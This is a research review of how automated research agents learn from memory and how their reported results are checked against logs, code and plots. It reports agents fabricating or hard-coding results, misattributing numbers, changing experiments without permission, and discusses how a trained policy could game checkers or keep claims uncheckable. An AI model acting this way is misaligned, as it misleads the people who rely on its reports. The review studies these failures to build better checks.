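Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026) measured how much one chance outcome can affect the next decision through a written lesson. The study used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with a choice of two tools. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

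Nakayashiki scripted the previous run to separate chance from skill. In the script, an agent used either the better or the worse tool, and the study then assigned either a success or a temporary error. If the better tool failed, the agent had made a sound decision but had bad luck. A model wrote a lesson from the run using the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous result and one memory item, and chose a tool. The gap between the tools was large enough that one more outcome could not reverse their ranking.

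Eleven models gave about 90,000 answers in all. The table shows how often they chose the worse tool after a run with the better one.

| Memory item | Told that the better tool had failed | Told that it had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from the failure | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Lesson written from the success | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Bare instruction to use the worse tool | 17.6% | 15.0% |

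The reported failure and the failure lesson each had little effect alone. Together they raised the share of worse choices by 11.2 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6), after subtracting the reported outcome's effect on readers given an irrelevant fact. The lesson added no observations about the tools to those the reader already had.

Individual models varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in this comparison, while Qwen 3.8 Max chose it in 39.1% of cases after reading a failure lesson. Kimi K3 ignored the bare instruction in all 1,024 answers, yet it chose the worse tool 12.5% of the time with a failure lesson. A safeguard that only screens memory for suspicious commands would therefore miss failure lessons that lead models to choose the worse tool.

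Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. The effect was 4.2 points for the half of the logs in which failures were described as independent one-off events, and 18.1 points for the other half, where a reader could reasonably have suspected a continuing fault. In three examples that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson was to switch tools after an error within a run, but the reader applied it to the first choice of the next run.

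Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool succeeded by chance, readers chose it again in 0.4% of cases when given the lesson and 0.3% when given an irrelevant fact. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank's instructions for failures require an account of what went wrong and how to prevent it, which presupposes a fault. Another is that hundreds of recorded runs contradicted any lesson in favour of the worse tool. A research agent rarely has such a record for a new method, so this result is only weak evidence that lucky successes are harmless in research.

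Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. Adding a short note that asked the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same neutral instruction for successes and failures, with an explicit option to recommend no change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change helped much with Mistral Large 4. The tests also favoured writers that ignore outcomes, because no failure in the study gave new information about a tool. In research many failures are informative, and an agent that dismissed them all as bad luck would learn nothing from them.

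### When wrong memories carry good grades

Some systems store a grade with each memory, and the grade affects how much the agent relies on that memory. This can create a loop that *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) calls the Echo Gap. The agent gives its own wrong answer a good grade, later treats the answer as a proven example, and makes new mistakes that it also grades as correct. If the system ranks memories by grade, it retrieves the overrated ones more often. Even if it ranks them by similarity alone, the agent can still trust overrated memories too much when it sees their grades.

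On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 endorsed 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini endorsed 54%. These are false-positive rates in the same sense as for judges of experiments.

A simple model of the loop shows how the errors build up. Let $p$ be the share of trusted memories that are wrong, and suppose the agent's error rate rises with it, $e=e_0+\kappa p$. The agent stores new answers as trusted when it grades them correct, so the share moves towards

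$$p_{\text{next}}=\frac{e\cdot\text{FPR}}{e\cdot\text{FPR}+(1-e)\cdot\text{TPR}}.$$

Asadolahi and colleagues measured these quantities on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. Before answering each question, the agent looked up its four most similar past attempts. Its self-grades had an FPR of 0.76 and a TPR of 0.90, a discrimination of only 0.14, with $e_0=0.32$ and $\kappa=0.38$. If the memory starts clean, the equation predicts that 28% of memories will be wrong after one step, 39% after two and 43% after three, with the share levelling off at 45%. The observed share was 42%.

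The fit is good, but $\kappa$ may overstate the influence of memory. If an agent got several similar questions wrong, the next one is probably hard for it too, whatever it reads from memory. The researchers found that, within every difficulty band, errors rose with the share of wrong memories. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because questions within a band still differ in difficulty.

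A better test is to correct the grades and see what changes. A method called LUCID flags a stored query if it crashes or gives inconsistent results, returns nothing where the question expects an answer, or searches for a name that is not in the question. About 90% of the flagged queries were wrong. LUCID then lowers the query's grade without deleting or rewriting the memory.

| Agent | Questions answered correctly |
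|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% |
| Memory with self-grades | 54.0% |
| Memory with grades corrected by LUCID | 56.9% |

The last two figures are averages over two orderings of the questions, in which LUCID gained 1.9 and 3.9 points. Wrong grades evidently reduced the agent's accuracy, although even the uncorrected memory was slightly better than no memory.

Asking a stronger judge to regrade the memories was much less effective. On the factual questions, the correlation between stored grades and the truth started at 0.22. Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised it to 0.32, and averaging three judges' grades raised it only to 0.27, because the judges' errors overlapped with each other and with the original errors. A checker that looked up outside evidence raised it to 0.81. Looking up a fact is close to having the answer key, so that figure is too optimistic for research, where the closest equivalent is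 a new run of the experiment.

### One diagnosis and a narrowing search

A repeated diagnosis can also narrow the search. Gao and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a trial scores badly, the model offers a single explanation, such as a learning rate that is too high, and the coding agent acts on it. If the next trial also disappoints, the model tends to stick to its explanation even when the evidence is ambiguous. The agent then makes a series of small corrections when it should try several alternatives. After enough failures, agents also tend to replace the proposed components with standard ones, and so stop testing the original idea.

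Camyla addresses this problem by requiring several diagnoses at once. After a disappointing trial, a diagnostic agent writes five suggestions across several categories: the design of the network, its numerical settings, errors in the code, and gaps between the proposal and the code. At least one suggestion must check for such a gap. Two coding agents then each choose one or two suggestions to implement. The system continues with the version that scores higher and records the other in memory.

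A search for a better way to outline the optic disc in eye images shows why this check is useful. One proposal was to vary the resolution with the complexity of each part of the image. The first implementation used a fixed grid instead and scored 0.610 on the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with the correct outline from 0 to 1. A later version that did vary the resolution scored 0.799. A judge who saw only the first score could have concluded that the idea was bad, even though the first version hadn't tested it. The difference between the two scores overstates the idea's value, though, because the search started from a network that already scored 0.783.

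The ablation is only weak evidence for the remedy because it covered just five datasets, which the researchers had also used while developing the system.

| | Five suggestions | One prescribed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets on which the system beat the baseline | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Average gain in Dice, percentage points | 1.85 | 1.02 |
| Average position of the first successful trial | 4.8 | 7.3 |

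The success counts differ by only one dataset. The average gains are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which reports a gain of 18.58 points for the full system on one of the five datasets. For the average to be 1.85, the other four would have to lose more than nine points combined, but three of them counted as successes, so each of those could have lost at most half a point. The comparison also changed the entire feedback format, so it can't show how much the check for gaps contributed.

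Five suggestions did not always keep the search broad. On a set of intestinal scans, all ten trials of one proposal stayed within the same basic design. The best of these reached a Dice score of 67.6%, below the baseline's 71.8%. None of the 60 trials in the system's two runs on that dataset beat the baseline.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

An agent can also test a lesson before it enters memory. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, began by measuring what happens without such a test. They let agents write free-form lessons after tasks and compared performance with and without each lesson on four groups of cases:

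- the original task and small variations of it
- different tasks that call for the same behaviour
- tasks that look similar but where the lesson should not apply
- tasks the agent had already solved.

Many lessons helped on the second group but hurt on the third. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Errors accumulated as the agent stored more lessons, especially when it chose them only because they had improved the original task. Narrowing when a lesson applied often removed the harm and kept the benefit.

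Their system therefore turns each lesson into a hypothesis that states when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect and how to check it. The system applies the lesson temporarily and stores it only if it passes three tests.

| Test cases | Number | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the lesson should help | 8 | Average score rises by at least 0.03 |
| Cases designed to expose an overly broad lesson | 16 | At most 5% fail |
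| Tasks the agent already solves | 16 | Average damage is at most 0.01 |

If a useful lesson has a few concentrated failures, the system retests it once with a narrower condition. In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidates. It rejected another 101 that had met the requirement for improvement but failed 22.8% of the cases designed to expose overly broad lessons. An agent that checked only for improvement would have stored those 101 too.

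The full method solved 39.8% of tasks on WebArena, a test of web navigation, and 78.8% on AppWorld, a test of working with apps. With the same language model, a rival method that keeps rewriting a playbook from feedback solved 26.4% and 68.2%. The advantage on WebArena was smaller against a stronger rival, which solved 36.7% with GPT-4o, while the full method solved 39.2% with that model. Changing one component at a time shows more clearly which components matter.

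| Version | WebArena | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39.8% | 78.8% |
| No tasks the agent already solves | 38.2% | 76.9% |
| No cases designed to expose broad lessons | 37.4% | 75.8% |
| No tasks where the lesson should help | 36.8% | 74.9% |
| A language model judges the lesson | 36.7% | 74.1% |
| No structured hypothesis | 35.6% | 72.9% |

Replacing the executable checks with a language model's judgment hurt results more than dropping any one group of test cases. Dropping the cases designed to expose broad lessons also raised the share of stored lessons that were harmful from 3.6% to 10.6%.

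In a test with 16 cases, a 5% limit on failures allows none, but a lesson that fails 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a more cautious rule, which requires statistical confidence that the true failure rate is below the limit. At 95% confidence, that rule would require at least 59 cases without a failure.

Even the small tests require many runs. Comparing the agent with and without a lesson on 40 cases takes 80 runs, and the system considers up to three lessons per task, so a task can require 240 runs unless the system reuses earlier results. That may be practical when a run means filling in a web form. In machine learning research, a lesson about a broken software library takes little compute to test this way, but testing a lesson such as "gates help with long texts" requires training new networks with and without gates,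 several times each.

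## Checking a diagnosis against the numerical outputs

Some errors in a diagnosis are easy to find because they contradict the experiment's files. If a judge writes that the attention gate lowered the loss to 4.41 but the metrics file contains 4.52, a few lines of code can catch the mistake. A grounding check compares the statements in a diagnosis with the files they describe, such as logs, configurations and saved results. A research loop can run this check before it computes the reward, so that a verdict based on wrong numbers receives no reward.

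### The check, step by step

Suppose a judge writes that the gate lowered the validation loss from 4.57 to 4.41, averaged over three seeds, and that the method is therefore an improvement. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. A full check of this diagnosis has six steps:

1. Split the diagnosis into claims. This one contains two values, a description of where they came from (validation data, three seeds) and a verdict that depends on all of these.
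2. Find the files each value should come from. The code looks up the three runs with the gate by their identifiers. It does not search for the number 4.41, which could appear anywhere.
3. Confirm that the runs finished and used the stated data, settings and seeds. A run that crashed halfway also leaves a loss in its log.
4. Recompute the value with fixed code from the most basic outputs available. If the system saved the loss on every validation batch, the code averages those and ignores any summary the agent wrote.
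5. Compare the two values within a tolerance. For a claim with two decimals, rounding explains a difference of up to 0.005. If recomputing means training the network again, the tolerance must also cover normal variation between runs.
6. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unchecked, and adjust the reward.

A simple rule for the last step is

$$R=V\prod_{j=1}^{k}c_j,$$

where $V$ is the verdict, 1 or 0, and $k$ is the number of claims it depends on. A supported claim has $c_j=1$, a contradicted one has $c_j=0$, and an unchecked one has $c_j=\lambda$, somewhere between 0 and 1. Multiplying is safer than averaging. If the reward were the share of supported claims, a diagnosis with nine correct but trivial numbers and one invented result would still earn 90% of the maximum.

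Each system below carries out some of these steps. None of the studies trained a policy on the check's outcome, so their error rates come from agents that had not learned to get past the check.

### Confirming that a run exists

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that focuses on the third step. Before an experiment, the agent writes a contract that lists the run's identifier, the files it must produce and the acceptable range of each metric. Three language-model agents must approve the contract. After the experiment, code queries MLflow, a program that logs machine learning runs. A claim enters the report only if the run exists, its status is "finished", every required file exists, and any metrics named in the contract are within range.

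Chen compared three versions of the system on eight tasks.

| Version | False claims | Verified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that ask the agent to check itself | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Verification after the run | 2 of 8 | 5 or 6 (the paper's tables disagree) |
| Approval before the run and verification after | 0 of 8 | 7, with one blocked in advance |

The evaluation used only eight tasks, each taking two to eight minutes. Each version attempted each task once, always with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chen argues that one attempt is enough because a run identifier either exists or doesn't. The query does give a definite answer, but the agent may save its files on one attempt and fail to on the next. A system that made false claims on 30% of tasks would still have about a 6% chance of making none in eight tasks.

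The version with prompts alone did not have to log anything to MLflow, so its eight failures show that records were missing, but the agent may still have done some work. In the middle version's two failures, the verification step rejected the claims. Verification alone may therefore have been enough to keep false claims out of the report, while advance approval saved the time spent on two badly specified runs. Advance approval also blocked a task that the middle version had completed and verified.

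The published procedure never compares the number in the claim with the number in the log. One of Chen's examples of a false claim is a reported accuracy of 94.3% when the metrics file contains 76.2%. This claim would pass if the contract accepted any accuracy above 70%.

### Numbers that belong to something else

Searching the agent's files for a reported number is not enough to make that comparison, because the number may be there but describe something else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers in a benchmark where nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. Of the 211 numbers that were results, the files supported 158. Another 47 appeared in the files but described something else, and only 6 had no source at all. When the sample was reweighted to represent all the numbers in the papers, the misattributed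 numbers made up 81% of those without support.

Some of the mistakes were easy to miss. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but the value was the standard deviation of a different run. Another attributed the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 to its own method. A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match was a log entry for a step that had taken 1.57 seconds.

Searching an agent's files for each number led to 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers being accepted. The search also found a match for 88% of the numbers that the researchers had deliberately altered, because the files contain so many values that almost any number appears somewhere in them.

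Their own checker is a fixed program that also looks at the words around each number. It first collects every stored value $u$ that rounds to the reported value $v$, which has $d$ decimals:

$$|u-v|\le \tfrac{1}{2}\times 10^{-d}.$$

It then scores how well the words around the number in the paper, $C$, match the words in the stored value's label and file path, $E$:

$$s=\frac{|C\cap E|}{\sqrt{|C\cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

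For example, if the sentence has nine relevant words, the label has four, and they share three, the score is $3/(\sqrt{10}\times 3)\approx 0.32$. The program then repeats the search with ten slightly altered values, or decoys. For a reported 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The program certifies the reported number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

In one paper, the program certified an entropy of 0.8749 bits after matching it to a stored value of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It did not certify a reported result of 0.1000, which matched 24 stored values, because the best match was a configuration setting.

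Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 each number with its context and the three best-matching entries, and asked it whether the evidence supported the claim. The table compares the three approaches on all 211 numbers. The last column shows the difference between the two acceptance rates, which corresponds to a judge's discrimination.

| Check | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted | Difference |
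|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 100% | 94% | 0.06 |
| Fixed program | 49% | 13% | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% | 0.59 |

The language model separates supported from unsupported numbers best, but it accepts nearly three times as many unsupported ones as the program does. It would give the better reward if its errors were random, but in training a policy could learn to produce the misattributions that the model accepts, as Zhou's policy did with wrong answers in arithmetic. The stricter program may therefore be safer. Requiring both to accept a number worked well on the claims that nobody had used for tuning, where 51 of the 52 numbers that passed were correct.

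The program also has a weakness as a reward, because it reads labels in files that the agent's code wrote. An agent could get a wrong number certified by storing it under the right label. Looking up runs by an identifier that the research system assigns would make this harder.

### Claims that nobody can check

Of the 85 numbers that the program certified, 78 (92%) were supported. But it certified only about 34% of the supported numbers in the held-out test papers. This estimate corrects for the labelled sample having a larger share of certified numbers than a typical paper. Among the numbers the program did not certify, 57% of those in the test papers and 72% of those in the development papers were supported.

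These figures make $\lambda$, the weight of an unchecked claim, hard to choose. With $\lambda=0$, an honest verdict that depends on two numbers would be rewarded only about 12% of the time, assuming the program certifies each number independently. With $\lambda=1$, an agent could avoid every check by keeping no usable records. Intermediate values only partly solve these problems.

Making honest claims easier to check would be better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents store results in files under descriptive labels and insert values into reports from those files instead of retyping them. A research loop can enforce this because it controls the software that runs the experiments. Once honest agents rarely make claims that can't be checked, a low $\lambda$ does them little harm.

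Record-keeping may already explain part of the differences between agents. Across 99 papers, the program certified an average of 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers really are, because among hand-labelled supported numbers the program certified 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 49% for the rest. However, they drew the sample so that certified numbers made up about 40% of it in every paper, which brings the two rates closer together. If 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's numbers were certified and most of those certifications were correct, the program must have found over half of that agent's supported numbers, well above its overall rate of a third, probably because the agent's files were easier to match.

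### Reading and running the code

A number can match the right file without measuring anything, so Chen, Zhao and colleagues also check the code in *FABSCORE*. (Their lead author also led MLR-Bench and is not the Chen behind EviBound.) Their system, FabScore, gives a paper and its code to a coding agent, which lists every numerical result and figure label as a claim. The agent looks for contradictions between the paper, the code and the stored logs, and runs the experiment if reading doesn't settle a claim. It then gives each claim one of six verdicts. The table shows how often each verdict occurred among 6,978 claims from 144 AI-written papers, with the last two verdicts combined.

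| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code or its output supports the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code used different data from the paper's description | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code followed a different procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The code produced a different result | 3.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence | The agent could not check the claim | 28.8% |

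The three kinds of fabrication add up to 21.2%. Fabrication here includes bugs and wrongly implemented formulas as well as invention. The rate varies by source, from 0.4% of claims for FARS, a recent system, to 53.6% for MLR-Agent, the reference system from MLR-Bench.

Comparing reported numbers with stored ones mainly catches result fabrications. In 86% of these cases, the paper contradicted a log or results file. One paper claimed a gain of about 10 percentage points, but the file showed 2.2. Experiment fabrications were more than five times as common, and in 45% of them the code used simulated or hard-coded values in place of part of the experiment. One program produced a success rate by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, and the paper reported 85.5%. Someone would have to read the program to discover that no agent had attempted the task. The true share of mismatched results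 may be somewhat higher than 3.0%, because a claim with several problems gets only the label for the earliest stage that went wrong.

Six researchers reviewed the fabrications that FabScore had found in 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of the 144 found with Claude Code as the checking agent, a precision of 98.6%, and 270 of the 337 found with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a precision of 80.1%. They did not look for missed fabrications, but the results suggest that Claude Code missed many, because Codex found 128 more confirmed cases in the same papers. If both agents divided the papers into claims in much the same way, Claude Code found at most about 53% of the fabrications.

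Chen and colleagues suggest using fabrication rates as a reward signal in training. The fabrications a checker misses would then matter at least as much as its precision. A policy that loses reward for detected fabrications can improve its score by reporting honestly, by fabricating in ways the checker misses, or by making its claims uncheckable. More than a quarter of the claims are already uncheckable, and FabScore doesn't count those as fabrications.

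Even so, reading the code imperfectly is much better than reading only the paper. FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 papers submitted to a conference for AI-written research, and the conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 13.8% of them. Most of the reviews that caught something relied on contradictions within the paper.

### How often the check itself is wrong

Other automated checks are less precise. In *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026), four language models looked for four kinds of error in papers by three research systems. Human evaluators then judged 270 of the flagged errors and confirmed 203, or 75.2% (95% interval 69.7% to 80.0%).

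| Type of error | Flags confirmed |
|---|---|
| Method described incorrectly or invented | 90.2% |
| Faked results | 75.3% |
| Mathematical errors | 71.4% |
| Nonexistent or incorrect citations | 51.6% |

If a system cancelled the reward after every flag, about a quarter of those penalties would be mistakes. The exact share is uncertain because people also found the cases hard to judge. Another evaluator reviewed 90 of the flags and agreed with the first assessment on 77% of them (Cohen's kappa of 0.54). A flag is therefore better used to trigger a closer check, such as rerunning the code, than to cancel a reward on its own.

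YouRA, a research system built by Woo and colleagues, also checks its work as it runs. It keeps a permanent record linking each hypothesis to its evidence. After each experiment, a detector checks for mock data and hard-coded results and sends anything it finds back for repair before later stages can use it. After correction for mistaken flags, YouRA's 30 papers contained an estimated 317 errors, compared with 429 for MLR-Agent and 298 for AI Scientist-v2. YouRA did clearly better than MLR-Agent, but the small difference from AI Scientist-v2 could be due to chance. The researchers did not test YouRA without the detector, so the detector's own contribution is unknown.

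### Correct numbers and an unsupported verdict

Comparing the numbers correctly is not enough to show that a method is better. Suppose a baseline averages 71.2% accuracy over three seeds, and a new method averages 72.0% over another three. Every run finished, both averages are correct, and the judge reports an improvement of 0.8 points. But the standard deviation between seeds is 0.9 points for both methods, so the difference could be due to chance.

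The uncertainty in the difference between the two averages, its standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9^2}{3}+\frac{0.9^2}{3}}\approx 0.73,$$

so the improvement is only about 1.1 standard errors. If the two methods were equally good, a gain at least this large would appear about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from −1.2 to +2.8 points, so the method could be clearly better or clearly worse.

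A grounding check can handle this by testing "improvement" as a separate claim. Fixed code computes the interval from the individual runs and accepts the claim only if the whole interval is above zero. In this example, the correct result is "not established" rather than "no improvement". Detecting a true gain of 0.8 points with 80% probability takes about 20 seeds per method, far more than most research loops can run for every idea.

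The test also has to account for methods that pass by chance. In 20 independent comparisons of methods that are no better than their baselines, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The code therefore needs the records of every attempt, including any that the diagnosis leaves out.

### Experiments that no longer test the claim

A harder problem arises when the code runs and the numbers are real, but the experiment no longer tests the claim. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with ABE-Ralph, a system that tries to reproduce well-known machine learning papers. Before the agent writes any code, a contract sets out the original paper's claims and the data, baselines, components and metrics needed to test them. The contract also limits how the agent may repair a failed run. For example, if the computer runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer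 images at a time but may not shrink the images.

The system completed 93% of its 30 reproduction runs without a technical failure, but its audit found problems in 17 of them. Four cases show how a real result can be misleading.

| Method | What ran | Why it didn't test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, for learning to act by trial and error | All nine simulated-robot runs crashed, but a simple balancing task worked | The report claimed success at continuous control, and the balancing task involves only discrete choices |
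| DDIM, for generating images quickly | The new method, but not the older DDPM | The claim was that DDIM is faster than DDPM |
| ViT, for classifying images | Training from scratch on a small dataset | The claim assumes pretraining on a very large dataset |
| PEGASUS, for summarising text | Training from scratch on 50,000 examples | The claim concerns the benefits of a particular kind of pretraining |

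The last two experiments reversed the original conclusions. Older image networks beat ViT, and PEGASUS scored 32% below BERT, an older language model. A numerical check would confirm these results, and a judge could then record two successful methods as failures.

The most common problem, found in 16 runs, was an incomplete experiment. In six runs the agent had changed the procedure without permission, in five it had omitted or replaced an essential part, and in four the small scale had reversed the conclusion. Some runs had several problems. The remaining problem, in two runs, was that the agent had saved its results under unexpected names, such as "acc" where the checker looked for "accuracy". The checker failed to match the files, and a reward based on the check would penalize that failure as if the result were false.

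ABE-Ralph's audit has three parts. A numerical check compares the results with those in the paper, a semantic check assesses whether the evidence supports the claims, and a structural check tests whether the code contains the required components. Yu and colleagues removed each check in turn and scored the quality of the resulting work. The full system's work scored 44.2 out of 100.

| Part removed | Change in score |
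|---|---|
| Numerical check | −0.7 |
| Structural check | −1.6 |
| Semantic check | −5.5 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that checking numbers is not enough and that the semantic check matters most. The cases above support the first conclusion, but the ablation is weak evidence for either. The numerical check is supposed to test whether the new method beats its baseline and whether its result is close to the published one. The procedure they published only tests whether the expected names appear in the results file, and the outcome doesn't affect the final decision. The ablation also removed instructions from the agent's prompts, so the scores may reflect worse guidance during the experiment rather than errors that a check failed to catch.

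The semantic check is a language model that reads the agent's report alongside a list of the paper's claims, so it can make the same mistakes as any other language-model judge. In the published procedure, it doesn't receive the logs or the code. Yu and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with the audit, so we don't know how many false alarms it raised or how many problems it missed. The 13 runs they call clean are the ones in which the audit found no problems.

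A comparison with Claude Code gives a better idea of what the whole system adds. Claude Code received the same constraints in its prompt, but not ABE-Ralph's workflow or audit. ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 and Claude Code 51.0 on a measure that combines design, reliability, rigour and completeness. This score does not directly measure whether an experiment tested its claim.

Fixed code could have caught several of these failures without a language model's judgment, by checking whether the DDPM baseline had any results, whether all nine robot runs finished, and whether PEGASUS loaded its pretrained weights. Someone has to put these requirements in the contract before the experiment starts, which is easier for a famous paper than for a new idea. Whether a small experiment can reveal an advantage that appears only at large scale is a scientific question, and for a new method, perhaps nobody knows the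 answer yet.

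## Checking a diagnosis against plots

A diagnosis can contain only correct numbers and still leave out what happened during the run, which a plot may show at a glance. The table gives four hypothetical results that look like successes until someone plots them.

| Reported result | What a plot shows |
|---|---|
| The attention gate reaches a loss of 4.41, against 4.57 for the baseline. | The 4.41 is the lowest point of a run that diverged. The loss then climbs steeply until training stops. |
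| A classifier is 90% accurate. | Its output has collapsed to one answer, which happens to be right for 90% of the test set. |
| The gate finishes slightly ahead of the baseline. | The two curves cross just before the end, so the ranking depends on when training stopped. |
| The gate lowers the loss by 0.04 on average over five seeds. | Four seeds show no gain, and the fifth shows a gain of 0.20. |

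Fixed code can detect each of these problems, but only if someone anticipated it and wrote a test for it. A reader looking at a plot can also notice problems that nobody anticipated.

A research loop uses a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images, to read plots. A script draws the plot, and the VLM receives it along with a task description, a claim or a list of criteria. It returns a description, a list of problems and a verdict. The surrounding program then sends the experiment back for repair or lets it continue. Like other diagnostic rewards, the verdict has a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate.

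### The AI Scientist-v2

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (April 2025) built this kind of review into The AI Scientist-v2, a system that starts from a broad research topic and produces a finished paper. Its experiments go through four stages: a working prototype, tuning of the settings, the main experiments, and ablations. In each stage, the system searches a tree in which every node is one experiment. A language model writes the plan and code for each experiment. The system runs the code, which saves losses and metrics as arrays, then plots the arrays and passes the plots to a vision-language model.

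The system marks a node as "buggy" if its code crashes or if the VLM finds unclear labels, a missing legend or a misleading plot. The search sometimes picks a buggy node to repair and otherwise picks a working one to improve. A language model chooses among the working nodes based on their metrics, training dynamics and plot quality. At the end of each stage, a language model also selects the best node as the starting point for the next.

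The system then repeats the selected experiment with different seeds. These repeats could show that its good result was luck, but Yamada and colleagues describe them as a source of averages and error bars for the paper, not as a reason to reconsider the choice.

The plot review during the search mostly checks whether a figure is clear, not whether a conclusion follows from it. An experiment whose plot lacks a legend gets the same label as one that crashed, and an invalid experiment passes if its plot is tidy. Plot quality also counts in the selection, so a method can advance partly because its figures look better.

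The review during writing comes closer to checking conclusions. The VLM receives each figure with its caption and the passages that refer to it. It is instructed to describe the image, judge whether the caption matches, and assess how well the text explains the figure.

This review missed at least two errors in the system's best-known paper. Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance, averaging 6.33 out of 10. When they examined that paper, they found a caption that misinterpreted the validation loss. In another figure, a network with attention clearly outperformed one without it, which contradicted the paper's claims. They also found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which an ordinary plot of the results would not reveal. They evaluated the system through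 its finished papers, so the plot review's effect on the search is unknown.

### Plots as checkpoints

A plot check can also test whether the result makes scientific sense. *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) adds such a check to cmbagent, a system of agents for scientific data analysis. The check runs on each new plot. GPT-4o first uses the task description to list the features that a correct plot should have. A VLM then compares the plot with the list, without seeing the code.

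In one test, the agents plotted how strongly the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the early universe, varies at different angular scales. According to the list, the first peak should have been near 220 on the horizontal axis, with a height of about 5,600. In the plot, it was near 900 and orders of magnitude too high. Another agent read the vision-language model's comments alongside the code and found that the program had applied the same scaling twice, and the corrected plot passed.

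This check depends on knowing roughly what the plot should look like. Nobody knows that for a new attention layer, but a list could still include how well the baseline should perform. Such an entry would have exposed the badly trained neural network in Fei and colleagues' energy study.

In a second mode, cmbagent treats a surprising plot as a reason to run more experiments. In one example, the agents had to test whether a single bell-shaped curve described a spectral line. The choice between competing models went as follows:

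1. The VLM noticed a dip in the middle of the line and a W-shaped pattern in the residuals, the differences between the data and the fitted curve.
2. A second agent, which never sees images, proposed five models, including the original. It also chose a metric for comparing them, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters.
3. The coding agents fitted all five models and plotted the curves over the data.
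4. The VLM used the scores and the plot to choose a model with an absorption dip in the centre.

The model with the best BIC was the one the researchers had used to generate the data. The original model's BIC was more than 6,000 points worse, and a more complex rival's was 17 points worse. The BIC alone would presumably have picked the same model, so the plot mainly helped by showing that the original model was wrong.

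Gandhi and colleagues then built a benchmark of ten similar tasks, with data on oscillators, epidemics, spectral lines and the microwave background. An attempt counted as a success if the system identified what had produced the data. The table shows the results for different combinations of language models.

| System | Tasks solved out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Coding agents alone, with no feedback on the result | 2, 2 and 3 |
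| Planning agents and one researcher agent, reading printed statistics | 4 and 5 |
| Full workflow, with a judge that reads only text | 5 and 5 |
| Full workflow, with a judge that sees the plots | 7 and 8 |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison, because they use the same two judge models with and without images. With plots, GPT-4o solved the same five tasks as before and two more, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five and three more. This is encouraging, but each system attempted each task only once. Even if plots made no difference, three changed outcomes would all be improvements one time in eight.

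The judge without images also depended on the summary statistics the coding agents printed. Gandhi and colleagues report that text-only systems often overlooked systematic patterns in the residuals. Fixed code can test for such patterns, so part of the advantage of seeing images might disappear with better statistics.

The original hypothesis was wrong in all ten tasks, so the benchmark can't measure how often the judge would flag a correct model as wrong or replace it with a worse one.

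### How well models read figures as evidence

*SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell if a table or figure supports a claim. The claims came from 180 published papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine, and each claim was paired with the table or figure that supports it. For most claims, annotators then altered the evidence so that it no longer supported the claim, for example by swapping two names in a legend. Models had to label each of the resulting 1,664 examples as supported or refuted.

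The table gives two scores on the test set. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall, giving equal weight to supported and refuted claims. Pair accuracy is the share of claims for which the model labelled both the original and the altered evidence correctly. Random guessing would give a pair accuracy of 25%.

| Reader | Macro-F1, tables | Macro-F1, figures | Pair accuracy, tables | Pair accuracy, figures |
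|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81.7 | 75.4 | 65.6% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 74.6 | 66.3 | 52.0% | 38.3% |
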